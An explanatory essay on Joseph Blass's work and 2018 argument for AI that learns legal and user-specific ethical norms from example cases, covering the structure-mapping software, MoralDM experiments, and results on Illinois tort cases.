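# Joseph Blass's case for AI that learns legal and ethical norms from examples

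## Common law, analogy and the experiments before 2018

Joseph Blass studied computer science and law together at Northwestern University, where he built programs that learn moral and legal norms from example cases. In a short paper, *Legal, Ethical, Customizable Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he argued that AI should obey the law of its users' society and, within that law, follow its users' own ethics.

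That position is one answer to the problem of value alignment, which is how to make an AI system act according to human values. Part of the problem is technical, since someone has to get the norms into the machine. A norm is a legal or ethical standard about what a person may, must or must not do. The other part is deciding whose values the machine should follow, because people disagree about ethics even within one country.

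In the United States and many other countries, legislatures pass statutes, which state general rules in fixed wording, and judges make common law by deciding particular disputes and giving reasons. Each decided case can serve as a precedent. A judge who later faces a similar dispute should apply the same rule, unless the judge has the power to change it and chooses to. Often no court has written the rule out in full, so lawyers have to infer it from how earlier courts treated the facts of their cases. Where those cases are ambiguous, lawyers argue about what the rule was.

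Lawyers routinely compare cases, but legal scholars disagree about whether these comparisons determine how judges rule. Blass described the range of views in his doctoral thesis, *Extracting and Applying Legal Rules from Precedent Cases* (2023). The judge and scholar Richard Posner held that analogy is part of legal rhetoric, and that judges actually decide by applying clear rules or, where there are none, by weighing policy. Edward Levi and Cass Sunstein held that courts discover the rules they apply by comparing cases. Lloyd Weinreb thought that judges resolve some disputes directly by their similarity to an earlier one, because any general rule omits some particulars of the case at hand. Blass's software is closest to Levi's view, since it compares decided cases and keeps what they share.

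### How the software compares cases

The software rests on structure mapping, a theory of analogy that the psychologist Dedre Gentner published in 1983. Suppose that Alex hits Bill in one case and Carl hits Dave in another. The relation "hits" is the same in both, so Alex corresponds to Carl and Bill to Dave. This holds even if Alex looks more like Dave, because the theory gives more weight to the relations among the parts of a case than to the features of each part. If Alex's blow made Bill angry and nobody recorded how Dave felt, the match suggests that Dave got angry too. Gentner's followers call this kind of guess, which may be wrong, a candidate inference.

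The Structure-Mapping Engine (SME), which Gentner developed with the computer scientist Kenneth Forbus and others, does this for cases written as statements in formal logic. It first pairs all statements of the same kind, even where the pairings contradict each other. It then groups the pairs into small consistent clusters, in which each person or event has at most one counterpart. Finally, it joins the clusters, largest first, leaves out any that conflict, and carries unmatched facts across as candidate inferences. It scores long chains of connected facts higher than scattered resemblances. In an example from Blass's thesis, "Edna insults Francis" does not match "Greta attacks Helen" by default. The two do match if each act upset its victim, because pairing the acts then allows the whole causal link to match.

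Running SME on every case in a large memory would take too long, so a companion program called MAC/FAC first selects a few candidates. It reduces each case to a list of numbers recording the kinds of things and relations in it, then roughly measures the overlap between the new case and each stored one by taking the dot product of their lists. SME then does a proper comparison with up to three of the highest-scoring cases. The rough score doesn't reflect how the facts connect, so a story about a bomb in a restaurant tends to retrieve another such story, however much the two differ morally. People's memories work in much the same way, so this behavior suits a model of human recall, but it makes it harder for a program to find the right precedent.

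The third program, the Sequential Analogical Generalization Engine (SAGE), merges cases. When a new case is similar enough to a stored one, SAGE combines them into a generalization, an abstract case with placeholders where the individuals differ. Each fact in the generalization has a probability equal to the share of the merged cases that contained it. Blass illustrates this with three dogs, a golden retriever, a yellow Labrador and a Dalmatian. "Has four legs" gets a probability of 1.0 and "has yellow fur" gets 0.67. SAGE discards facts that fall below a preset cutoff, but if the cutoff were 0.6, its generalization about dogs would include yellow fur just because two of the three examples happened to be yellow. Adding more dogs of other colours would correct this, so the generalization depends a good deal on which examples the program gets.

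### MoralDM

Blass's own experiments began with MoralDM, a program from Forbus's research group that models moral decisions. In *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making*, Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues (2008) wanted to reproduce people's answers in psychology experiments where counting lives would not predict them. In one dilemma, a convoy is taking food to a refugee camp during a famine. Redirecting it to a larger camp would save 1,000 people, but 100 people in the first camp would die. Participants tended not to redirect it.

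Psychologists explain such answers by sacred or protected values, things like human life that people refuse to trade away whatever the gain. MoralDM has rules for these values. It translates the dilemma from simplified English into logic, adds up the consequences of each choice, and checks whether a sacred value is at stake. Diverting the convoy scores 900 and doing nothing scores −900. If no sacred value were involved, the program would choose the option with the higher score. Because one is involved, it raises a parameter, k, from 0 to 1, which makes it less sensitive to quantity. It then treats the two scores as close to each other and chooses inaction.

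An analogy module ran alongside these rules. It used SME to compare the dilemma with every solved dilemma in memory and took the choice that most of the matches supported. Where the rules and the analogies disagreed, the program followed the rules. The combination agreed with people on all eight dilemmas in one test and on 11 of 12 in another. In the second test, the rules alone got only eight right. They failed on a question about Israeli settlements, for example, because nobody had written a rule that land can be a sacred value. Analogies to solved dilemmas, such as one about saving a nature preserve, settled three of the four that the rules had missed. This is the earliest evidence in this line of work that examples can fill gaps in written rules.

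The evidence has two weaknesses. An answer counted as correct if it matched the participants' answers, so a system with a perfect score would have reproduced the majority's mistakes. And when Dehghani and colleagues tested the analogy module alone with a growing stock of cases, it answered more dilemmas correctly, but its share of wrong answers did not fall. It went from 18 to 25 percent, which was not a statistically significant change.

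### The 2015 experiment

Comparing a new dilemma with every old one would not work for a memory as large as a human's. In *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, Blass and Forbus (2015) had MoralDM retrieve cases with MAC/FAC and used SAGE to merge cases into generalizations. They asked whether these generalizations worked better than single cases.

Blass and Forbus chose their dilemmas to be confusing. In one, a bomb in a restaurant threatens nine guests, and someone could throw it onto the patio, where it would kill one guest. In the paired dilemma, someone could throw a guest onto the bomb. Both actions kill one person and save nine, but people generally accepted throwing the bomb and rejected throwing the guest. The principle of double effect, an old idea in moral philosophy, accounts for the difference: a person may cause harm as a side effect of preventing a greater harm, but not as the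 means of preventing it. The experiment used four such pairs. Each dilemma had the same moral structure as three others and the opposite structure to the remaining four, and the one most similar to it on the surface was its pair, which had the opposite answer. They left out their other dilemmas because the right answer to those was always to do nothing, which a program could have got by luck.

They tested each dilemma against every possible training set drawn from the other seven. The training cases came with the right choice and a justification for it. The program then looked for an answer in four ways:

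- by retrieving from generalizations only;
- by retrieving from single cases only;
- by retrieving from both together;
- by running SME against every case, as a slow baseline that should always find the best match.

A consistency check rejected any match whose candidate inference contradicted a known fact about the new dilemma, so the program could give only the right answer or none. The accuracy figures therefore measure how often it found a usable precedent.

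With one to four training cases, the method of retrieval made no significant difference. With five to seven, generalizations alone did better than both single cases and the mixture, and they matched the exhaustive baseline exactly across all trials. With all seven cases in memory, every method except single cases scored perfectly. The program also needed fewer consistency checks when it used generalizations, and the number of checks did not grow with the library. It had to retrieve again 35 percent of the time with single cases, against 25 percent with generalizations. The earlier MoralDM had reached at most 75 percent on the same dilemmas by exhaustive matching. The new consistency check and some extra reasoning at the start account for part of the gain over that figure.

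Blass and Forbus attribute the benefit of merging to how MAC/FAC retrieves cases. Its first stage relies on surface features, and a single case has many of them. Merging a bomb story with a trolley story that has the same moral structure makes the bomb and the trolley less prominent but keeps the structure, so surface features are less likely to lead retrieval to the wrong twin. Exhaustive matching did just as well without merging, which fits this explanation because it skips the rough first stage.

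The authors called the results preliminary, with eight dilemmas that all depended on one principle. They correctly note that the program followed the principle of double effect without anyone having stated it, but hand-written rules had already determined, for each dilemma, whether the harm was a means or a side effect. The program learned from examples which way that fact should count. In 2016, Northwestern Engineering's *Making Computers Reason and Learn by Analogy* contrasted SME with the data-intensive deep learning behind Google's Go-playing program AlphaGo, and reported that "a handful of stories suffices" for such a system to decide as people do in experiments. A handful was enough partly because much of what the system needed was supplied before it received any stories.

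### Exceptions and common sense

Blass also tried writing norms down as rules. Ordinary logic handles "do not use other people's things" badly, because the rule has exceptions and the exceptions have exceptions. Defeasible logic uses default rules, which hold until another rule overrides them, and its conclusions can be either "presumably true" or definitely true. Blass and Horswill (2015), in *Implementing Injunctive Social Norms Using Defeasible Reasoning*, used it to give video game characters manners. By default, it is rude to eat a friend's burrito. Permission or starvation overrides that default, though the starvation rule could be overridden in turn if the friend were starving too.

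In Blass and Horswill's test, a character visited a friend who had told her not to touch anything. She wandered around doing almost nothing until hunger threatened her life, then ate and went back to doing nothing. She never watched television, because going without it did not threaten her life. The rules worked, but a person had to think of every one, and Blass and Horswill doubted that anyone could write enough of them to cover human manners. Some norms hardly fit the rule format. For example, whether you know someone well enough to use a nickname depends on many small pieces of evidence, none of them decisive. The same research group continued to work on defeasible norms. Olson's *A Formal Theory of Norms* presents a calculus for deriving which norms a person believes from their statements and for resolving conflicts among those statements.

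Learning from stories is difficult for a different reason, which is that storytellers leave out what everyone knows. Blass's 2018 paper gives the examples "Jim threw rocks at Bob" and "Jim threw crumpled paper at Bob", which have the same structure. A program that matches structure will treat them alike unless it can infer that rocks injure people. Analogical chaining was meant to supply such knowledge. The program stores "common sense units", small cases of a few facts each, and fills in a story by drawing one analogy after another. Each inference helps it retrieve the next unit.

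In *Modeling Commonsense Reasoning via Analogical Chaining* (2016), Blass and Forbus tested analogical chaining on seven questions from a standard test of common sense. Their program answered six correctly, using two or three analogies for each. It failed a question that asks whether a mother called an ambulance because her son lost his cat or because he fell out of bed. The program got this one right only after the researchers deleted some stray facts that the language software had produced. It inferred that someone she loved was hurt, considered a loud concert as a possible cause, and concluded that her son was the one hurt and that he had fallen.

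They had also written the 32 units with these questions in mind, distractors included, and had edited many of them by hand. So the result shows that chaining can work, but gives little idea of how it would have done on the full test, where text-based programs of the time scored between 63 and 70 percent. A 2017 follow-up, *Analogical Chaining with Natural Language Instruction for Commonsense Reasoning*, addressed part of the problem by letting people teach the units in natural language.

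### A model of one person's morals

In his doctoral proposal, *Interactive Learning and Analogical Chaining for Moral and Commonsense Reasoning*, Blass (2016) wanted a system that would learn the morals of its individual user, whereas MoralDM had modelled what a society tends to think. He reasoned that programmers could not write out each person's morals, and that users might lack the technical skill to do it themselves or might not understand their own morals well enough.

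The user would first tell the system a story with a moral point. Chaining would fill in what the story left unsaid, such as the difference between throwing rocks and throwing foam balls. The system would then gather similar stories from the public and ask the user which illustrated the same principle. The rest would serve as near-misses, similar cases that help show where the principle stops applying. For each story, the system would predict which actions were right or wrong and compare its predictions with the user's labels.

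Blass proposed treating a moral domain as mastered, and ending training on it, once the core facts of the system's generalization stop changing and its labels consistently match the user's. Both conditions are needed, since a generalization can settle on the wrong features, as with the yellow dogs, and labels can agree for a while by luck. But he did not specify how many stories or what rate of agreement this required. Because the stories would all have been chosen for their likeness to the first one, a system could meet both conditions and still go wrong in a situation unlike any of them. Blass listed as an open question whether SAGE could capture moral subtleties at all.

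## The 2018 argument for teaching AI by example

Blass presented *Legal, Ethical, Customizable Artificial Intelligence* in New Orleans on February 2, 2018, at the first AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). It was one of 20 student posters on the program in AIES's *Poster sessions* (2018). Applicants to the student program had to send a thesis summary of up to two pages, and AIES's *Submission Information* (2017) asked them to cover the background, the central question and the work done so far. The paper is therefore a doctoral student's account of research still under way. Blass reviews his earlier experiments in it and announces new ones, but he reports no new results. The argument itself takes up less than a page:

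1. An AI system must obey the laws of the society in which it operates.
2. The law leaves many ethical questions open. On those questions, neither the AI system nor its maker should impose an ethics on the user.
3. People find it hard to state common law, or their own ethics, as rules that a machine could follow.
4. People can give cases that show when a rule applies and when it doesn't.
5. An AI system should therefore extract principles from such cases, apply them to new cases, and explain how it did so.

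Blass supports the first premise by pointing to self-driving cars and to medical, legal and financial systems, whose decisions can affect people's lives, health and wealth. For the second, he notes that ethical intuitions vary across and within cultures. He argues that just as an AI system sold abroad must follow the laws of both the maker's and the buyer's countries, makers should not force their own ethics on users who disagree. The comparison is loose, because a foreign law comes from a legislature or court with the authority to bind the maker, but one customer's opinions about honesty have no such authority. The comparison still supports the weaker claim that building a product doesn't entitle the maker to decide how it should behave everywhere.

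The third premise has more support than Blass had room to give. He allows that some statutes may translate easily into rules, but says that common law rarely does. Courts often leave their rule unstated. When they do state it, their wording does not bind later courts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*. In one famous case, a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposing snail. The court held the manufacturer liable, although she had no contract with it. The ruling might cover only drinks, everything people consume, or any article that can injure someone if the maker is careless.

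Even a rule that a court states may turn out not to be the real one. In his 2023 thesis, Blass gives the example of a court ruling that Bob trespassed because he crossed Alex's land without permission and destroyed Alex's begonias. Later courts decided that crossing the land was enough. They said that the earlier court had misunderstood which facts its own decision depended on, not that they were changing the rule.

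For personal ethics, Blass's simpler reason is that the average user could not list all of a norm's exceptions and explain how each one applies, even if the norm sounds easy to express.

### Whose norms, and how to specify them

Blass uses "customization" to mean that the individual user sets the ethical norms the system follows wherever the law, which comes from the user's society, leaves room. He offers no procedure for the norms of groups in between, such as a family, a workplace or a religious community. He cites differences between cultures as a reason for customization, but a culture's norms would reach the system only through the opinions of each user. If a hospital's doctors and patients shared one system and disagreed, the paper would not help the hospital decide whose cases to teach it.

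Blass never uses the phrase "value alignment", although AIES's *Call for Papers* (2017) included it among the suggested topics for students. He still answers the two questions usually discussed under that name, which are whose values AI should follow and how those values are specified. He puts society's laws first and the user's ethics second, and says people should specify them by supplying cases.

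Someone could agree that AI should learn from cases without agreeing that users should decide what it learns, or the reverse. A company could use cases to teach a system the company's own values, and a user could customize a system by ticking boxes on a settings page. Evidence that programs learn well from cases would therefore not show that users should choose the cases.

### A constructed example: white lies

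Blass's one example of an ethical question that users should settle is when to tell a white lie to spare someone's feelings. He doesn't develop it, so the details below are invented. Suppose a user has an AI assistant that answers messages for her, and she teaches it about lying with four cases.

| Lie | About taste? | Much at stake? | User's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling a friend that his bad haircut suits him | Yes | No | Acceptable |
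| Telling a host that a dull dinner was delicious | Yes | No | Acceptable |
| Telling a friend that a worrying medical symptom is nothing | No | Yes | Wrong |
| Telling a colleague that an unfinished task is done | No | Yes | Wrong |

All four verdicts fit both "lie only when little is at stake" and "lie only about taste". If SAGE merged the two acceptable lies into a generalization, it would assign "about taste" and "little at stake" a probability of 1.0 each, so the probabilities would not favor either rule.

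Now a friend asks whether her novel is ready to send to a publisher, and the user thinks it is not. The assistant may say yes under the taste rule, because whether a novel is good enough is a question of taste, but not under the stakes rule, because the friend could waste her best chance with that publisher. If the user says that lying here would be wrong, the taste rule is out. That leaves the stakes rule and "lie only about taste, and only when little is at stake", which also fits all five cases. Asking whether the assistant may blame traffic when the user is five minutes late because she overslept would separate these two, since that lie is trivial but has nothing to do with taste. Each of these questions eliminates a rule, which a hundred more cases about haircuts would not do.

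The table also doesn't show the judgments that went into making it. Someone had to choose taste and stakes as the features to record, and had to classify the novel's readiness as a matter of taste, when it could just as well be a prediction about what publishers buy.

Courts face similar choices. Brewer (1996), in *Exemplary Reasoning*, analyses *Mills v. Wyman*, a Massachusetts case about a father who promised to repay a stranger after the stranger had cared for his gravely ill son. Some earlier judges had written that a moral obligation was enough to make a promise enforceable, which would have bound the father. Chief Judge Parker noticed that all of those cases involved a legally enforceable debt that the law had later cancelled, for example through bankruptcy. He made this an extra condition, so the father did not have to pay. The broad rule and the narrow rule both fitted the earlier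 results, as the two rules about lying did. Unlike Parker, who had to choose a rule himself, the assistant can ask its user which one she meant.

### Objections to the premises

Several rules can still fit the same cases even when more cases are added. Stevens (2018), in *Reasoning by Precedent*, points out that any set of decisions is consistent if every feature is allowed to count. She imagines a cruel parent who rewards one child for cleaning her room, punishes the other for doing the same, and justifies the difference by saying that one of them has a missing tooth.

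Brewer's reply, the best one, is that cases can constrain the choice of a rule without settling it. A proposed rule must produce the right results and also have a plausible justification, which the missing tooth does not provide. Blass's paper offers part of a reply too. He wants people to give exceptions as well as ordinary cases, and he wants the system to explain itself, so that a user who learned her assistant had lied "because it was a question of taste" could correct it. He doesn't explain in the paper how to find the cases that separate one rule from another, though the near-misses in his 2016 proposal were a step towards that. SAGE also cannot tell a plausible justification from a silly one.

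Blass also treats common law and personal ethics as more alike than they are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a court must either follow a binding precedent or distinguish it, which means pointing to a difference in the facts that justifies a narrower rule. It must do so even if it thinks the earlier court was wrong. A person who comes to doubt an earlier decision can reconsider it.

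The legal philosopher Larry Alexander makes a related point in *Bad Beginnings* about reflective equilibrium, a method in which people adjust both their general principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two agree. He notes that the earlier judgments stay fixed when people reason from precedent instead. An AI system that treated its user's examples as precedents would hold her to opinions she had given up. Letting her withdraw or relabel a case would fix this, but Blass doesn't discuss it.

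Customization raises the problem of harmful norms that break no law. A user might see nothing wrong with humiliating a rival or stringing along a lonely admirer. Blass's only explicit safeguard is that the system follows its user's ethics "where legal", and much cruelty is legal. He does write that people accept each other as holding a range of distinct ethical principles. On a strict reading, this would limit customization to views that other people recognize as reasonable even when they disagree, which would exclude cruelty. But he doesn't draw that limit or say who would enforce it.

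A better reply, which is not in the paper, is that a maker can refuse to let its system help with a few things and still leave the rest of ethics to the user. That concedes something, since the maker would then be setting some norms that the law does not. (Blass later came to distrust values that people implant in machines, at least where the machine would act as a judge.)

The assistant's choices also affect people other than the user. The friend with the bad haircut never agreed to her views on white lies. One can answer that he has no say when she lies to him in person either, and that the assistant only acts for her. The paper offers another answer by putting the law first, because much of tort law exists to protect people from what others do. These answers work fairly well for an assistant that writes messages, but less well for self-driving cars, which Blass mentions at the start of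 his paper. A pedestrian could reasonably object if the risks a car takes within the law depend on its buyer's ethics.

Finally, Blass makes no exception for unjust laws. Under his proposal, a system would have to commit a wrong that the law commands, though if the law merely permits the wrong, the user's own ethics apply and she can have her system refuse to take part. A defender could reply that any exception requires someone to decide which laws deserve obedience, and that if the maker decides, it is again imposing its ethics on users. Blass doesn't make this reply, and it is a poor one for people whose government orders persecution.

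Learning from precedent adds to the difficulty because past decisions count even if they were wrong. Higher courts can overrule some of them, but until they do, a system that learns from decided cases would follow the old rule. In a note to his thesis, Blass mentions the objection that systems built for existing law cannot recognize when a law is unjust and must change.

### The dispute over analogy in law

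Blass's method assumes that comparing cases is a good way to learn law. If judges include analogies in their opinions but don't use them to reach decisions, a program that learns by analogy may be using the wrong method.

Posner thought analogies were decoration, and harmful too. In a passage that Patry quotes in *Copyright and Analogical Reasoning* (2006), Posner wrote that analogies hide the policy grounds of a decision by drawing attention to the cases being compared. One disputed case concerned a hotel that relayed radio broadcasts to its guests' rooms. The Supreme Court found the hotel liable for copyright infringement, and Justice Brandeis compared the broadcasts to a live orchestra, for which the hotel would clearly have needed a license. The Court later found cable companies not liable for relaying television, and compared them to viewers switching on their sets. Patry finds it hard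 to believe that the likeness between a radio and an orchestra forced the first result. He suggests that the real reason may have been a wish to encourage efficient licensing.

Alexander and Emily Sherwin go further and deny that reasoning by analogy, as such, is possible. They hold that judges can only reason morally or apply rules. Any two cases are alike in countless ways, so a judge needs a rule to pick out the similarities that matter. For example, Alexander says that driving a Toyota at 65 miles per hour is "like" driving an Acura at 65 and "unlike" driving a Honda at 50 because the speed limit is 55.

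Blass replies in his thesis that Alexander and Sherwin define reasoning as conscious deliberation in language, which excludes the quick, partly unconscious recognition of similarity that cognitive scientists call analogy. Sherwin also sees practical value in comparing cases. In *A Defense of Analogical Reasoning in Law*, Sherwin (1999) argues that the practice keeps legal change gradual, whatever its rational force. Sherwin (2006) adds that judges who search old cases for analogies can better assess the consequences of a proposed rule.

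Levi, Sunstein and Brewer take positions in between. Levi and Sunstein think that courts find their rules by comparing cases. Sunstein adds that courts deliberately leave their reasons incomplete, which lets people with different moral theories agree that two cases are alike without first settling which theory is right. Brewer describes the search for the rule in more detail. A judge in doubt guesses at a rule that would sort the known cases correctly, checks whether it has a good justification, and revises the rule or the justification until they fit. He applies this to a case of theft from a passenger's cabin on a steamboat. Innkeepers were strictly liable for thefts from guests' rooms, but railroads were not strictly liable for thefts from their sleeping cars, and the court treated the steamboat like an inn.

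Weinreb, Frederick Schauer and Barbara Spellman think that analogy actually helps judges decide cases. In *Legal Reason*, Weinreb calls reliance on analogy the distinctive feature of legal reasoning. In Blass's summary, Schauer and Spellman credit lawyers' expertise, which lets them see quickly and without conscious thought which similarities are relevant. Stevens thinks that rule-based and analogy-based theories can both be defended against the usual objections. She prefers to include analogy because comparing cases helps a judge notice the best arguments for following a precedent and the reasons for distinguishing it.

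Blass's 2018 argument depends only on the claim that comparing decided cases can recover rules that fit later decisions. This could be true even if Weinreb is wrong and judges never decide by analogy. In his thesis, Blass observes that legal scholars had argued about comparisons between a new case and an earlier one. He suggests that lawyers also compare the earlier cases with each other as they read, and that this is how they learn the rule. He offers this as a hypothesis and does not claim that his software proves it.

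The skeptics' arguments still matter for the method. If judges decided a line of cases on policy grounds that don't show up in the facts, comparing the facts won't reveal those grounds. A program also needs some standard of relevance, just as a judge does, and SME's preference for connected facts is a general standard, not a specifically legal one. The cases themselves supply some legal relevance. Alexander notes that later courts know a precedent only through the facts its judge reported, and that the judge's reasons influenced which facts were included. This makes learning easier, since the judge has already left out much of what is irrelevant. But it also means that a program working from those facts gets some help from the judge's reasoning, even if it never sees the explanation.

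### The research plan

Blass planned to look for a consistent set of real cases that illustrated subtly different rules in different jurisdictions. He suspected legal language was too complex for software to translate into formal logic. He intended to measure how much of it the software could handle and to have experts translate the rest.

The first experiment would test how well SAGE could use a series of precedents to derive the rule that judges applied in later cases. Real case law suits this test because the next decision in the series shows whether SAGE got the rule right. Where it failed, Blass would try changes by hand to find ones that led to the right rule. In later experiments, he would try to automate the changes that helped.

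One proposed experiment concerned rerepresentation, or describing the same facts in different terms so that more cases match, such as redescribing a shove and a kick as harmful contact. Another would add mechanisms of attention so that the program could learn which facts a comparison must include and which to give less weight. This addresses the skeptics' question about relevance most directly. A possible last experiment would turn generalizations into explicit if-then rules that a program could apply by ordinary logic. Blass eventually ran versions of the first experiment and the last on Illinois tort cases.

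He also planned a theoretical study of what computer models of law could and could not do. His stated goal for the thesis was to define what it would take to use example cases to teach an AI system to behave legally and ethically. Yet every experiment he listed was about law. None involved users teaching a system their own ethics, where there would be no later court decision to check the answer against.

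## Tests on Illinois tort cases, 2022 and 2023

To test his method on real law, Blass needed cases that judges had decided without relying on statutes. He found no suitable collection, so he built one. In *The Illinois Intentional Tort Qualitative Dataset* (2022), Blass and Forbus present 88 cases from Illinois, where they worked. The cases contain 112 claims in tort law, which lets people sue over wrongs done to them. Of these, 43 concern trespass (going onto someone's property without permission), 40 battery (harmful or offensive touching), 17 assault (threatening immediate harm) and 12 self-defense, which excuses an act that would otherwise be a tort.

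Blass searched legal databases for decisions after 1870, then traced the cases they cited and the cases that cited them. He dropped decisions that gave no reasons, that a higher court had overturned, or that had no related cases. He also avoided negligence, the most common tort claim, because it depends on what a "reasonable person" would do. Blass notes in his thesis that law professors often define this standard as whatever the jury thinks is reasonable.

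### From a court's opinion to logic

*Bishop v. Ellsworth* illustrates how he prepared the cases. The court's statement of facts names three small boys who entered Dwayne Bishop's salvage yard in Canton on July 21, 1965, without his permission. They found a partly buried bottle with $12,590 in it on top of a landfill. They took the money to the chief of police, who deposited it in a bank, and the boys gave the notices that an Illinois statute required.

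Blass rewrote this as seven short sentences. The first four state that the plaintiff owns a salvage yard, that the defendants are young boys, that they entered the yard, and that "the plaintiff did not permit them to enter." The other three cover the bottle of money, the police chief and the notices. He left out the names, the date, the landfill and the bank, and added that the notices were in a newspaper. None of these changes affects the trespass, but they mean that both the judge and Blass had selected the facts that the program received.

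A language program from Forbus's group translated the simplified sentences into formal logic. When a sentence was ambiguous, Blass chose the right reading by hand. The software could often do this itself, but he cared more about getting an accurate dataset than about testing the software.

A literal translation still omits facts that every reader would infer. From "the plaintiff climbed to the balcony", the program might record a climb, a climber and a destination, but not that the plaintiff is now on the balcony, which is what matters for trespass. Blass therefore wrote about 200 rules that detect such situations and add the missing facts. Some infer where people and objects end up, or which events cause damage or involve physical contact. Another infers that whoever owns a building owns its balcony. He wrote only rules that would hold outside a courtroom, and none for anything that a court's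 opinion treated as a question of law. Blass and Forbus admit that this line is hard to draw.

### Why SAGE failed, and the fix

SAGE relies on SME's similarity scores, which are higher when the matching facts are connected. The translated cases contained almost no connections, such as one event causing another, and the language software could not represent how the facts of a case led to the court's conclusion. As a result, nearly all the scores were tiny. With the threshold for merging at 0.1, SAGE merged only 3 of the 29 cases in which a court had found a trespass. At 0.01 it merged more, but often for bad reasons.

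*Conclusion-Verified Analogical Schema Induction* (Blass and Forbus, 2022) describes two trespass cases that SME matched incorrectly. In *Trout v. Bank of Belleville*, a motorcyclist rode into a bank's parking lot at night, hit a chain across the exit and died. In *Conklin v. Newman*, a man destroyed a fence that stood partly on his neighbor's land, and the neighbor's father later died. SME matched the two deaths instead of the two trespassers, who were the plaintiff in *Trout* and the defendant in *Conklin*. It also matched the motorcycle to the land because each belonged to a plaintiff. Requiring SME to match the two findings of trespass didn't help, because it paired the findings but still mismatched the facts that explained them.

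Their solution, conclusion-verified analogical schema induction (CASI), replaces the similarity threshold with a test:

1. Hide the court's conclusion in the new case.
2. Retrieve a stored case or generalization and match it to the new case.
3. Check whether the match yields the hidden conclusion as a candidate inference.
4. If it does, merge the two. If it doesn't, try other matches, and store the new case on its own if none works.

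CASI mostly helps by preventing bad merges, so that a case can later merge with a better match. *Trout*, for example, belongs with a case about someone who paved over part of a neighbor's lawn and parked on it. The method requires someone to tell the program in advance what form a conclusion takes. Blass and Forbus do not present it as a model of how people learn, although SAGE was one.

The researchers listed beforehand the facts that a generalization about each tort should contain. For assault, these were a threat, the person who made it and the person threatened. For trespass, none of SAGE's five generalizations was complete, while four of CASI's nine were. Some of SAGE's trespass generalizations kept coincidences, such as the fact that people in both cases were walking dogs. For both assault and battery, SAGE produced as many complete generalizations as CASI.

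The list for trespass requires an owner, a person or object on the property, and an act that brought them there, but it doesn't mention permission. A generalization could therefore count as complete and still classify invited guests as trespassers.

### Three ways to use the merged cases

In *Analogical Reasoning, Generalization, and Rule Learning for Common Law Reasoning* (2023), Blass and Forbus tested three methods that all start from CASI's generalizations. They left out self-defense because it takes two steps of reasoning, first that the act was a battery and then that the danger excused it. Of the remaining 100 claims, 71 were positive, meaning the court found that the tort had occurred, and 29 were negative. The imbalance arises because courts are more likely to publish decisions that find someone liable.

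The program had to work out the outcome of each claim after learning from all the other claims about the same tort. A full answer to a positive claim had to identify the wrongdoer, the victim or property, and the act.

Purely Analogical Precedential Reasoning (PAPR) decides a new case by direct analogy. It builds separate generalizations from positive and negative cases, then searches these and the cases that did not merge into any generalization for the best match. It adopts the conclusion drawn from that match only if every person and thing in the conclusion appears in the new case.

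Analogical Reasoning with Positive Generalizations (ARPG) uses only generalizations of cases where the court found liability. Blass leaves out failed claims because trespasses have something in common, while failed trespass claims may share only the absence of a trespass. ARPG matches a generalization to the new case and counts the candidate inferences, which are statements in the generalization that the new case lacks. If the only one is the conclusion that the defendant is liable, every element of the tort must be present, so ARPG finds liability. If there are others, ARPG treats them as missing elements and finds no liability.

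This works only if merging has removed everything irrelevant from the generalization. Blass thinks merging would do so with enough varied cases, but he calls this an unproven hypothesis and gives a counterexample. If every attacker in the stored assault cases wore clothes, ARPG might rule out assault by a naked attacker. He therefore also ran versions that tolerated one or two extra inferences.

Reasoning with Rules Learned from Generalizations (RRLG) turns the same generalizations into Horn clauses, which are if-then rules with one or more conditions and a single conclusion. It discards facts with a probability below 0.6, replaces the placeholders with variables, and makes the court's finding the conclusion. A simplified rule for trespass might be: if *x* owns land *p*, and *y* performs an act *a*, and *a* brings *y* onto *p*, then *y* trespasses on *p* by doing *a*. The program tries all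 its rules on the new case. A rule applies only if the facts satisfy every condition. If no rule applies, the program finds no liability.

For comparison, Blass and Forbus ran two language models on the simplified English descriptions. LegalBERT, a model trained on legal text, chose among four answers. The wrong answers swapped the parties, denied the conclusion, or did both. GPT-J, an open model, wrote its own answer after further training on four-fifths of the cases.

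### Results

| Method | First answer correct (of 100) | Positive claims (of 71) | Negative claims (of 29) | Six checked tries, partial credit (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned rules (RRLG) | 47 | 23 | 24 | Not applicable |
| Positive generalizations (ARPG), no extra inferences | 28 | 2 | 26 | 43 |
| Positive generalizations (ARPG), up to two extra | 32 | 11 | 21 | 71 |
| Direct analogy (PAPR) | 17 | 14 | 3 | 72 |
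| LegalBERT | 33 | 23 | 10 | Not applicable |
| GPT-J | 12 | 11 | 1 | 61 |

The first three columns of results use strict scoring. Blass's analogy methods received partial credit for naming the right wrongdoer and either the right victim or property, or the right act. GPT-J received partial credit for including the right conclusion anywhere in its output, even if it also contradicted that conclusion.

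In the last column, the program checked its answer against the court's decision and, if it was wrong, tried another match, for up to six tries. No one could do this with a live dispute, because the correct outcome isn't yet known. Blass and Forbus used the test to tell whether the program was reasoning badly from a precedent or retrieving the wrong one first. With six tries, direct analogy's score rose from 17 to 46 percent under strict scoring, and to 72 percent with partial credit added. A usable precedent was therefore often among the first few, and they concluded that better retrieval was one of the most promising improvements. The limit of six was arbitrary. It arose because the code Blass adapted for GPT-J produced three answers at a time, and he ran it twice.

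The learned rules did best on the first answer, the only one that counts for a new case, and significantly outperformed both language models. One likely reason is that RRLG tries every rule, while the analogy methods can fail by starting with the wrong precedent.

The 47 percent is less impressive given that a system with no rules would score 29 percent, because RRLG gets a negative claim right whenever none of its rules applies. The learned rules correctly identified 23 of the 71 torts that courts had found and missed the other 48. They also got 5 negative claims wrong that a system with no rules would have gotten right.

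The total score also may not reflect differences in the quality of the rules. When Blass and Forbus built rules from ordinary SAGE generalizations, the score was 48 percent, with all 29 negative claims correct but only 19 positive ones. Blass and Forbus observe that bad rules do well on negative claims because they fail to apply. The 23 correct positive claims are better evidence of learning, since the rules had to connect the right people to the right act. But that is only four more than SAGE's rules got right, and the overall difference between the two sets of rules was not significant.

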